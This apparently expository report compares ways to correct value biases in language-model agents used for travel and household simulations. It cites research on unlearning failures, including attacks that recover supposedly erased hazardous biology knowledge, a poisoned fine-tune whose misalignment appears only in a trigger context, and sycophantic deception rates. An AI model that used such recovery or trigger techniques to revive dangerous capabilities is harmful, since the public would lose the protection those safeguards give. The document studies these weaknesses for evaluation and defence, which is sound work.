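where p is the share of sampled answers that show the behaviour, and T is 1 if this answer shows it and 0 if it doesn't. Imran and colleagues took the target from the model's own answers to a prompt without the misleading hint. A planner could instead use a survey. If simulated commuters take the bus 40 per cent of the time and real ones 20 per cent, a bus answer earns −0.2 × 0.6, or −0.12, and any other answer earns +0.08. At 20 per cent every reward is zero and the pressure stops.

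The planner would need a separate target for each type of traveller and each price. A model can also reach the right share for the wrong reason. When Gupta and colleagues used this method on their smallest model, it came to favour the letter D, answering D to 54 per cent of questions without a hint. If a questionnaire always listed the car as option D, the same habit could look like a realistic preference for driving.

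The other problem is that a single human choice is neither true nor false, so the filter fails. Keeping only the questions on which the model's answer flips makes sense for a fact about Concorde, because Filton is always the right answer. But suppose a simulation is already perfect, with buses making up 20 per cent of both simulated and real trips, and the modeller pairs the trips of similar people at random. In 16 per cent of pairs only the simulated traveller takes the bus, and in another 16 per cent only the real one does. If the modeller keeps just the pairs that disagree, half of the human choices in the training set are bus trips, and a model trained to copy them would go from a correct 20 per cent to 50. The modeller would have to compare overall shares instead of individual trips, or train on all the data without a filter.

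### Would the change stay inside the simulation?

Tang and Khanna wanted honesty to spread to other contexts, and it did. After copying, the models were also less likely to give in to users when there was no system prompt telling them to agree. This kind of deception fell from 8.8 per cent to zero on QwQ and from 16.9 to 3.9 per cent on R1. A planner, by contrast, wants the change to stay within the simulation. If unlearned courtesy spread as easily as learned honesty, the agency's letters to the public would become ruder along with the simulated commuters, much as unlearning refusals on physical safety weakened refusals on other topics.

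Also training the model on ordinary use should limit the spread, but it may only hide the change from ordinary tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. An assistant altered for commuting simulations might pass every general test of politeness but be curt with a passenger who writes about her commute.

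Starting each simulation prompt with a code word would not reliably confine a behaviour to simulations. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied unsafe behaviour to an invented token, but the behaviour still appeared without it. Prompts that replaced the token with English synonyms often triggered it too. These experiments concern much worse conduct than impatience at a junction, but they show the need to test prompts that resemble a simulation without being one.

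Tang and Khanna stored each change as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a program can switch off. An agency could keep the two uses apart more simply by switching the adapter on for simulation runs and off for everything else. It would then not have to rely on the simulation prompt to contain the change.

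## Whether a behaviour has been removed or only hidden

An adapter hides a behaviour without removing it, because the model's original parameters stay the same and switching the adapter off brings the behaviour back. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews unlearning methods and sorts them by whether they are meant to remove something from the model or only suppress it. The methods meant for removal include gradient ascent, NPO and the subtraction of parameter changes, while those meant for suppression include adapters, filters, training on refusals or wrong answers, and scrambled activations.

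The review's main finding is that even the methods meant to remove knowledge seem to suppress it instead. Reversed training only rewards the model for making errors when text from the forget set appears in the prompt, and no theory guarantees that this cancels the original training. In one experiment that Ren and his co-authors cite, specially written prompts recovered 54 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

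Another experiment compared a model's activations for three groups of questions about invented authors: those it had unlearned, those it had kept and those it had never seen. The activations for all three groups were similar before unlearning. Afterwards, those for the unlearned questions formed a separate cluster. If the model had lost the knowledge, they should have resembled those for the unseen questions. When the researchers put an unlearned question and an ordinary one in the same prompt, the model failed the ordinary one too. Ren and colleagues conclude that the unlearned material triggers the model to answer as if it lacked the knowledge.

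### Evidence that would tell them apart

Some recovery techniques are powerful enough to make a model produce text it never learned, so recovering an item does not prove that it was hidden. A fair test applies the same technique to a control model that never had the item. If the unlearned model produces the item more easily than the control does, some trace of it remained. The control can be a model trained without the invented authors or, for a value from alignment training, the base model. There is no practical control model for a value that came from pretraining.

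Researchers can also look at where in the network the change occurred. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), activations in the first two thirds of the layers hardly changed after unlearning, and the difference appeared only near the output. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies the same problem in small artificial networks. A simplified example shows how little it can take to silence a feature. Suppose that a network reports a feature with the strength

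output = max(0, signal + bias)

With a signal of 0.8 and a bias of 0, the output is 0.8. Training that lowers the bias to −1 reduces the output to zero but leaves the signal at 0.8, so resetting the bias to 0 restores the original output.

Unlearning can also suppress the wrong part of an answer. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested a model that no longer named an invented author when asked. When the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer, the model usually completed them with the correct name. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the sentence pattern. Simulated travellers could likewise stop writing in praise of trams but still choose to board them.

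### A stress test of five methods

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tried to recover what models had supposedly forgotten. They used two open models, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, and multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Guessing gives 25 per cent. They compared five methods:

- RMU scrambles the activations for hazardous text.
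- ELM trains the model to answer as a novice would.
- NPO is the gentler form of reversed training.
- SimNPO is a version of NPO that does without a reference model.
- OrthoGrad strips from each forgetting step whatever would conflict with the retain set.

The worst-case score is the highest accuracy that any of several recovery techniques achieved. The researchers also had the language model GPT-5.2 write 100 boundary questions for each subject, which are harmless but close to the hazardous material. The results for Llama on biology were:

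| | Hazardous questions, asked directly | Hazardous questions, worst case | General knowledge | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69% | | 60% | 100% |
| RMU | 25% | 28% | 40% | 26% |
| ELM | 33% | 49% | 54% | 48% |
| NPO | 29% | 54% | 49% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 37% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 54% | 38% |

The RMU and SimNPO models answered direct questions about the unlearned material equally poorly. When testers tried to recover that material, the SimNPO model regained 79 per cent of the accuracy it had lost, while the RMU model regained only 7 per cent.

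Diamant and colleagues call the RMU result robust erasure, but the last two columns suggest broader damage to the model. It did barely better than guessing on harmless biology and lost a third of its general knowledge score. A model that cannot answer biology questions will fail the hazardous ones however they are asked. In cybersecurity, the RMU model scored 25 per cent on the boundary questions and 23 per cent on general knowledge.

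RMU did better on Zephyr. The general knowledge score fell by only one point, and the worst-case score on hazardous biology was 36 per cent, compared with 66 for the original model. But accuracy on the boundary questions dropped from 98 to 47 per cent.

The worst-case score covers only the techniques that the researchers tried and excludes direct questions. For SimNPO on Zephyr, it was 41 per cent in biology, although the model scored 46 per cent when asked directly. A human expert checked the boundary questions on cybersecurity but not the others. A model with 8 billion parameters answered every biology boundary question correctly, which is surprising for questions meant to be at doctoral level, so the wording may have revealed some answers.

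Some of the harmless knowledge that seemed lost near the boundary was only hidden. Zephyr after ELM answered 28 per cent of the harmless biology questions correctly, but 93 per cent when the prompt began with other boundary questions and their answers. Most of the other models scored exactly 25 per cent in that test, which is what a model would score if it always chose the same letter and the correct answers were evenly spread. The solved examples restored one model and seem to have broken others. A simulated agent's prompt is full of earlier decisions, so tests that use short, isolated questions may not show how a corrected model will behave in a simulation.

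Newer methods mostly slow the recovery of unlearned knowledge. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) started several unlearned models at the same 40 per cent accuracy on hazardous questions and tried to restore the rest of their lost accuracy. All of them recovered when the intervention was strong enough. Models unlearned with the paper's own method usually recovered more slowly, and the paper claims that the method increases resistance to recovery, not that it deletes the knowledge.

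### Harmless questions in the wrong company

An unlearned model can also fail on an ordinary question because of the text around it. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked unlearned models what pigment makes plants green. Zephyr, after unlearning with RMU, correctly answered chlorophyll, but when a harmless preface mentioned biosecurity, its answer began "This is a saaaa".

The same thing happened on a larger scale. After RMU, Zephyr scored 56.5 per cent on general knowledge, but only 29.5 per cent on a mixed test in which a question from the hazardous field preceded each ordinary one. The original model scored 58.1 and 55.9 per cent on the same two tests. Ling and colleagues reduced the damage by moving the activations for hazardous text towards those for nearby ordinary text, whereas RMU moves them in a random direction. Their model scored 42.2 per cent on the mixed test. When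 they reversed the direction, the model lost roughly as much hazardous knowledge, but its mixed score fell to 24 per cent.

This weakness would be hard to avoid in a travel simulation. The word "biosecurity" may rarely appear in prompts to a biology assistant, but nearly every prompt to a simulated commuter mentions a bus. If unlearning made mentions of buses trigger strange output, the simulated commuters would fail at the decisions the planner wanted to correct.

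### Agents that keep a memory

Changing a model's parameters does not change an agent's stored experiences. Suppose a simulated commuter took the bus for 20 days, and the program recorded each trip with a reflection such as "I care about the environment". The planner then corrects the model. On day 21 the program retrieves the old reflection and puts it into the prompt, the corrected model acts as the person it describes, and the program records another bus trip.

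*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this loop "backflow". It also runs the other way, because a model that still holds the deleted material can write it back into an empty memory. The paper's remedy, designed for medical records, cleans the memory first and then changes the parameters. The program tracks which summaries and reflections came from which records. When it deletes a record, it also removes items that depended on that record alone and keeps those that other records still support.

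An invented example shows how long an old habit can last. Let m be the share of bus trips among all the trips in an agent's memory, and let the corrected agent choose as follows:

probability of taking the bus = 0.10 + 0.5 × m

An agent whose memory matches its behaviour settles at taking the bus on 20 per cent of days, which we can take to be the right figure. But if its memory holds 20 days from before the correction, with bus trips on 60 per cent of them, it starts at 40 per cent. New trips gradually dilute the old ones, but the expected figure is still 34 per cent after another 20 days and 30 per cent after 60, so the simulation is wrong for months even though the parameters are right.

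In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three methods to make two 8-billion-parameter models forget some of TOFU's invented authors, then gave the models a memory and a search tool. Memory raised the scores on the forgotten authors in five of the six combinations of model and method. With one method on Qwen3, the score rose from 16.8 for the model alone to 30.1 with memory and 36.9 with memory and search. Of the three methods, this one gave the lowest score for the model alone but the highest with memory and search.

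Stored copies of the facts may not explain the rise, because the memory contained no record of the forgotten authors, according to a note in the study. Records about other authors may have revived what remained in the parameters, or they may only have supplied the usual phrasing, which would raise the score because it counts words shared with the reference answer. Low scores were also ambiguous. With search alone, Qwen3 returned blanks for between 24 and 58 per cent of the questions, and a blank is not evidence of forgetting.

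Telling an agent to forget something is not a reliable way to clear it from memory. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, gave six memory systems 135 such requests in ordinary language, and no system fully met more than 1.5 per cent of them. Some left the information easy to retrieve, often because they stored the same fact in a conversation, an extracted note and a summary, while others deleted far too much. Planners have an easier option because nobody needs a simulated commuter's past. They can wipe the memory and restart from day one, as long as the corrected model also rewrites any starting memories that the old one produced.

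### What an audit would show

A city that commissions a simulation may want proof that the modeller really corrected the agents. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a form of evidence for people who have asked a company to delete their data. For each answer, the company calculates

gap = average over the answer's tokens of [log p(original model) − log p(unlearned model)]

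The gap should be large for deleted data and close to zero for everything else. None of the 11 methods tested on TOFU provided this evidence while also forgetting well, preserving other knowledge and hiding from outsiders which data was deleted.

The remedy is to train the model until the average gap on the deleted data reaches about 6, which makes each token roughly 400 times less likely. The original model still drafts the answers, and the unlearned model is used only to detect drafts with a large gap. The system rejects those drafts and tries again. On a benchmark of news articles, this lowered the average score for preserved knowledge from 0.57 to 0.38.

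An outsider could check very little of this. Calculating the gap requires both models, which only the company has, and the rejection step deliberately makes the system's public answers look ordinary. The person who asked for the deletion would have to trust the company's figures. Even if the company reports them honestly, the figures show only that the unlearned model's probabilities changed, not that the data's influence is gone. Tiwary and colleagues also warn against using the method on models with published parameters, because the gap could help someone extract the deleted data.

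The measure does not suit a calibrated behaviour either. Lowering the probability of the answer "bus" from 40 to 20 per cent produces a gap of log 2, or 0.69. A gap of 6 would require lowering it from 40 to 0.1 per cent. In a more useful audit, an independent evaluator would run the corrected agents on scenarios the modeller had not seen and compare the agents' choices with human data.

### Which standard each use needs

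Shankar and colleagues describe three levels of forgetting. At the lowest level, the model stops showing the behaviour in response to ordinary prompts. At the next, the trace of the behaviour inside the model is weaker but still present. With complete forgetting, which is still not achievable, even someone with access to the model's parameters could not recover the behaviour.

A researcher running a closed simulation can accept the lowest level, because simulated commuters do not try to undo the correction. Ren and colleagues also think that suppression can be enough if it holds under the expected conditions of use. The researcher still has to test the correction under those conditions, with full profiles, accumulated memories and the new tolls or timetables that the simulation is meant to study.

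A public release needs a higher standard for the safeguards, but not for the correction. Little harm follows if somebody restores a simulated fondness for buses, but if the correction has weakened the model's refusals of dangerous requests, persistent users will find out. The attacks they can try depend on their access to the model. In the stress test on Llama and biology, the two conversational attacks raised no unlearned model's accuracy above 26 per cent, while the attack that used the parameters reached 62 per cent. Placing solved questions before the hazardous one raised the accuracy of Llama after ELM from 33 to 39 per cent. Zephyr after ELM was more exposed, since conversation alone brought its accuracy to 54 per cent. An agency that offers its assistant only as a service therefore has to test it against persistent questioning. If it publishes the parameters, it must also expect people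 to train the model further.

### Results belong to one version

A correction that passes testing today may fail after the model's next update. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on unrelated material can bring unlearned facts back, even when the new questions are about different invented authors and share only their sentence structure with the old ones. Tang and Khanna saw little relapse into deception after harmless training, so the risk varies, but an agency cannot know in advance whether its own update will undo a correction. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware also changes its parameters, though Ling and colleagues found that this moved the hazardous scores for their method by no more than two points.

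A modeller who publishes a simulation should therefore name the exact model file, its compression and the memory program, and repeat the tests when any of them changes. Repeating the unlearning can reduce the model's usefulness. Ren and colleagues point out that if each round removes 3 per cent of a model's remaining usefulness, 20 rounds leave it with 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent, of the original. A planner who corrects one distortion after another could remove the agents' bias towards the bus but also leave them unable to plan a day.

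## Correcting simulated agents without unlearning

The simplest way to avoid the damage from repeated unlearning is to change the model's prompt instead of its parameters. A persona in the prompt can specify preferences that age and income don't capture.

### Personas taken from real choices

When GPT-4o was given only a Swiss traveller's personal details and options, it predicted the Swissmetro far too often. In the same study, Liu, Li and Yin corrected most of this error through the prompt. They took 250 other respondents, who had each made nine choices in the survey, and had GPT-4o rate from 1 to 10 how much each person cared about time, cost, flexibility, habit, comfort and the purpose of the trip. These ratings served as personas. To predict a new traveller's choice, the program used the persona of a respondent similar in gender, age, income and usual mode of travel (car or train). It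 learned how to compare people on these traits from 200 further choices.

The last column scores the predictions for individuals, with 1 as a perfect score:

| | Train | Swissmetro | Car | Individual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 6.0% | 53.3% | 40.7% | |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 3.3% | 70.0% | 26.7% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o with example choices | 3.5% | 65.0% | 31.5% | 0.59 |
| Random persona from the same social group | 3.5% | 49.7% | 46.8% | 0.66 |
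| Persona chosen by learned similarity | 4.0% | 51.7% | 44.3% | 0.68 |
| Conventional logit model | 2.0% | 77.5% | 20.5% | 0.61 |

Having a persona at all produced most of the gain, and the learned matching added a little more. The personas' lead over the logit model on overall shares is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison recorded only each traveller's most likely choice. If the modeller adds up the probabilities instead, a logit model with the usual constants exactly reproduces the shares in the data it was fitted to.

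The test choices came from the same survey as the personas. A rating of how much someone cares about cost might help predict their response to a new toll, but the study did not test this.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior*, applied the idea to repeated decisions. Fifteen people chose between an expressway and a local road 160 times, with travel times that depended on how many of the others chose each road. During the first 80 rounds, a second GPT-4o agent compared simulated with real choices, described the likely cause of each error and proposed new wording for the personas. The program changed a persona only when a proposed version predicted recent choices better. This procedure, which the researchers call training, rewrites prompts automatically and leaves GPT-4o's parameters unchanged.

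In the last 80 rounds, the personas predicted 65.5 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 54.9 per cent for GPT-4o with a memory of past trips and no persona. According to the published shares, a much simpler rule, that everyone would stick to the road they had mostly taken in the first half, would have been right 62 per cent of the time. That rule fails for the six people whose preferred road changed, and for four of those six the personas beat all three other methods in the study. With only 15 people, it is hard to say how much the personas improve on the simpler rule.

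### Traits measured by economists

The prompt can also include traits that researchers have measured directly. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, tried this on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 coins and the other accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted almost anything above 20 coins.

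The researchers then gave each of 1,000 agents 21 traits measured in one real survey participant, including altruism, risk aversion and willingness to punish. Acceptance now rose gradually with the size of the offer, as it does in people. The gap between the simulated and human distributions shrank by 69 per cent for GPT-4o's responses but by only 18 per cent for its offers, perhaps because making an offer requires a guess about the other player. Gemini's responses were closer to the human ones with six traits than with 21, so more detail did not always help.

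This is encouraging for anyone who wants agents that sometimes retaliate. Telling every model to maximise personal gain had barely helped in the bargaining games, but here the agents differed from one another in ways real people do. But the traits and the human game results came from different groups of people, so the study could not show whether the right individuals turned down the low offers.

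### Describing the situation better

Some errors that look like a bias come from misunderstanding the task. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, repeated an experiment on queues with GPT-4o. Buyers decide whether to order a product that is equally likely to be worth $3.50 or nothing, and each period of waiting costs $1. In one version, some buyers know the product's value, so a queue is a sign of quality and an empty shop is a bad sign. When informed buyers are around, people buy less often if nobody is queuing, and a long wait puts them off less.

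Under ordinary instructions, the agents ignored the signal. They calculated that an order was worth $1.75 on average, which exceeds the cost of waiting one period but not two, so they bought only when there was no queue. When Kong and colleagues added a description of both versions of the experiment to the prompt, the agents reproduced the human reaction to an empty shop but still never joined a queue. When the prompt also told them to form an initial belief, consider what the visible cue suggested and update the belief, they started joining queues and the simulation reproduced both human findings.

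Correcting the agents did not require removing a value, and a planner who had tried to unlearn their reluctance to queue would have been treating the wrong fault. But the added guidance nearly states the mechanism that the original experiment was designed to demonstrate. The researchers could write it because they already knew how people behave, whereas a planner who wants to know how commuters will react to a new toll does not know what to write. The researchers also tested only whether the effects had the right direction and were statistically significant, so the agents may still react much more or less strongly than people.

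In *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to simulate 3,000 drivers choosing between two routes with the same average travel time, one less variable than the other. From these choices they estimated the parameters of prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains. These parameters predicted the results of an earlier experiment with people slightly better than the parameters estimated from that experiment itself (total error 0.068 against 0.081).

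The prompts, however, already described each driver's attitude to risk. In the five scenarios where drivers could gain time by arriving early, five of the ten profiles chose the same route every time. The researchers also decided how common each profile was, assigning 300 agents to each. In the first scenario, 66 per cent of the agents took the steadier route. Without the two most adventurous profiles, a student and a video blogger, the figure would have been 83 per cent. A modeller can therefore produce a wide range of population averages by changing the mix of profiles, and needs human data to know which mix is right.

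### Fine-tuning on what people did

A modeller with plenty of human data can train the model on it directly. Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026), in *HouseholdBench*, tested how well this works for American households. They drew 32 prediction tasks from six surveys. Eighteen ask for an ordinary forecast, such as how much a household will spend, given its history and the state of the economy. The other 14 ask how households respond to a policy, a shock or a hypothetical change, such as a stimulus payment or the loss of a job. For numerical answers, the score is

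relative error = the model's total error / the total error of assuming that nothing changes

A score below 1 therefore means that the model's forecast was better than simply assuming no change.

The researchers fine-tuned two open Qwen models on about 100,000 records from the 18 ordinary tasks and kept the policy tasks out of the training. They also tried averaging 16 answers for each household:

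| | Ordinary tasks | Policy-response tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters, one answer | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| The same, fine-tuned, average of 16 answers | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters, average of 16 answers | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 1.03 |

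On the ordinary tasks, the small fine-tuned models narrowly beat far larger general ones, and gradient-boosted trees did better than both. This conventional statistical method adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It also ranked first across all 32 tasks, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

Huang and colleagues report that the benefits of fine-tuning carry over to the policy tasks. The smaller model improved from 1.43 to 1.13 with averaging, but assuming that the policy would have no effect would still have given more accurate numerical forecasts. Fine-tuning made the larger model's numerical forecasts slightly worse. The trees' lead on policy tasks offers little help with a new policy, because the researchers trained them on data from each of those tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had no such training and still beat the no-change forecast by 14 per cent.

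Even the leading models tended to overestimate how strongly households respond. When asked how much of a permanent 10 per cent rise in income they would spend or donate, the median household said 5 per cent, while three leading models predicted 30 to 40 per cent. GPT-4o's simulated drivers responded too little, in that the value they placed on their time hardly rose with their wages. A general instruction to react more, or less, would correct one error and worsen the other.

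Averaging 16 answers is also much more useful for forecasting than for simulation. Suppose a model's answers for one type of household range from $2,000 to $4,000 a month and average $3,000. The average has a smaller typical error than a single answer, but a simulation that used it would assign $3,000 to every such household. To keep the variation between households, a simulation has to use single answers, and with single answers the fine-tuned models did no better than the no-change forecast on the ordinary tasks.

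Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, too. In the refusal experiments, it affected other topics about as much as unlearning did. Huang and colleagues trained adapters, which leave the original model intact. Fine-tuning is also more practical for users of closed models, because some developers offer it as a service in which the customer supplies examples to imitate and never handles the parameters.

### Using a base model

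If alignment training caused the distortion, a planner could use the model from before that training. Base models predicted people's choices better in most of the 120-pair comparisons, though not in one-off choices. Using a base model also doesn't require a forget set.

A base model continues documents, so the modeller has to present the decision as a missing entry in a document. The prompt might contain several completed rows of a travel survey, followed by a row for the simulated traveller with only the means of transport missing. As in the game experiments, the program reads the model's probabilities for the permitted answers, here "car", "bus" and "bicycle", and samples one of them. If the probabilities are right, the simulated population's choices will also have the right variety.

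Those experiments also showed how much base models depend on the prompt's format, so each new kind of decision needs its own template and checks.

Longer tasks are harder for base models. A base model asked to plan a family's day may write the plan, but it may also continue with another family's entry or a remark about the questionnaire. In a travel simulation, the model has to follow instructions to produce a schedule, correct it and convert it into a form the traffic simulator can read. In the demonstration by Liu, Yang and Yin, GPT-4o lost only four of 1,092 trips in that conversion. A base model would probably need further training to be as reliable.

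Base models also lack the safeguards that alignment training adds. This hardly matters if the program only reads the probabilities of three words, but it matters more if the agents write messages to one another. A base model will readily continue an abusive conversation in the same tone, so somebody has to screen the transcripts before publishing them.

An agency that relies on a commercial assistant would usually have to switch to an open model to get a base version. It would still need local survey data, because people who write about buses online are not representative of the people who ride them.

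### A separate copy for research

An agency can also keep the altered model away from the public. Its ordinary assistant uses the original parameters, while a second copy, with whatever correction the simulation needs, runs on a separate machine. Only the modelling team can prompt this copy, the system logs every run, and only the simulated trips leave the machine.

Using a separate copy of the model for simulation protects the public assistant's safeguards and also weakens the case for unlearning. Unlearning is attractive because it is supposed to be precise, and a copy that never answers the public needs much less precision. The modeller can fine-tune that copy heavily or use a base model instead, as long as the simulated choices match real ones.

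How carefully the agency has to guard the copy depends on what it contains. A published base model is already available to anyone, so storing it adds almost no danger. A model that no longer refuses dangerous requests is riskier to store, and the agency would do better not to create one for a traffic study.

Storing a separate copy is manageable for small models. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller HouseholdBench model takes up about 8 gigabytes and fits on a single graphics card. With a closed model, the developer would have to host the copy and control access to it, and the agency would have to rely on the developer's account of what had changed.

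### Leaving some choices to equations

For the near term, Liu, Yang and Yin advise dividing the work between language models and conventional models. Language models would handle the tasks that are hard to write as equations, such as drawing up a household's schedule, settling clashes between activities and changing plans after a bad trip. Conventional models would choose the means of transport and the route, because the relevant factors are measurable and planners have long experience of calibrating the equations. Liu, Yang and Yin did not test this hybrid.

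Equations are also far cheaper to run. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens at the time of the persona study. If a city had a million travellers and each choice of transport took a 1,000-token prompt, one choice per traveller would cost $2,500, and repeating this for 50 simulated days would cost $125,000. An office computer can simulate the same choices with a logit model.

The equations also show the response to a policy. In the earlier toll example, the planner could read the slope of 0.3 from the formula and compare it with slopes from other cities. A survey can supply such a slope even before the policy exists. The Swissmetro survey, for example, asked people whether they would choose a line that did not exist, at various prices. What people say in a survey may differ from what they later do, but the planner knows where the slope came from.

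The hybrid would remove value distortion from the choice of transport but not from the schedule. The agents in the *GTA* simulation had healthy habits and few evenings out, so their schedules were unrealistic as well as their transport. Errors in the schedule carry over to everything that follows. If real households make 10 trips a week and the language model schedules 12, even a perfect equation for the bus share will produce 20 per cent too many bus trips.

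Adapting to experience, which the hybrid leaves to the language model, may be another task that an aligned model does badly. It resembles the later rounds of the repeated games, where alignment harmed predictions most. Planners would need to compare simulated schedules and day-to-day changes with real travel diaries, just as they would calibrate the equations.

### How unlearning compares

The table compares these options with unlearning. There is very little evidence for the entries on new policies, because only HouseholdBench tested responses to real policy changes, and it did not cover travel.

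| | Data needed | Access to parameters | Accuracy under a new policy | Risk to safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller description of the task | Knowledge of how people see the situation | No | Depends on describing the right mechanism | None from retraining |
| Personas | Repeated choices or measured traits from a sample | No | Untested | None from retraining |
| Fine-tuning on human data | Many records; about 100,000 in HouseholdBench | Yes, or a developer's service | Numerical forecasts worse than assuming no change | Can weaken refusals |
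| Base model | Some example records, and data for checking | Yes, and a published base version | Untested; better at predicting repeated games | Has no trained safeguards |
| Hybrid | A survey with varied prices and travel times | No | Good if the survey covers the policy; schedules untested | None from retraining |
| Unlearning | Forget set, retain set and data for calibration | Yes | Mixed in the household survey | Can weaken refusals on other topics |
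| Restricted copy of an altered model | Same as for the alteration | Yes, or hosting by the developer | Same as for the alteration | Public assistant unaffected; copy needs guarding |

Unlearning needs the same travel data as fine-tuning to get the bus share right, even though a modeller can generate a forget set without a survey. That data could instead be used to build personas or fit a logit equation.

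The case for unlearning is strongest when the model's own knowledge overrides the prompt. In the household experiment, for example, unlearning produced variety that no prompt had. Even there, fine-tuning on the survey records alone might have worked as well.
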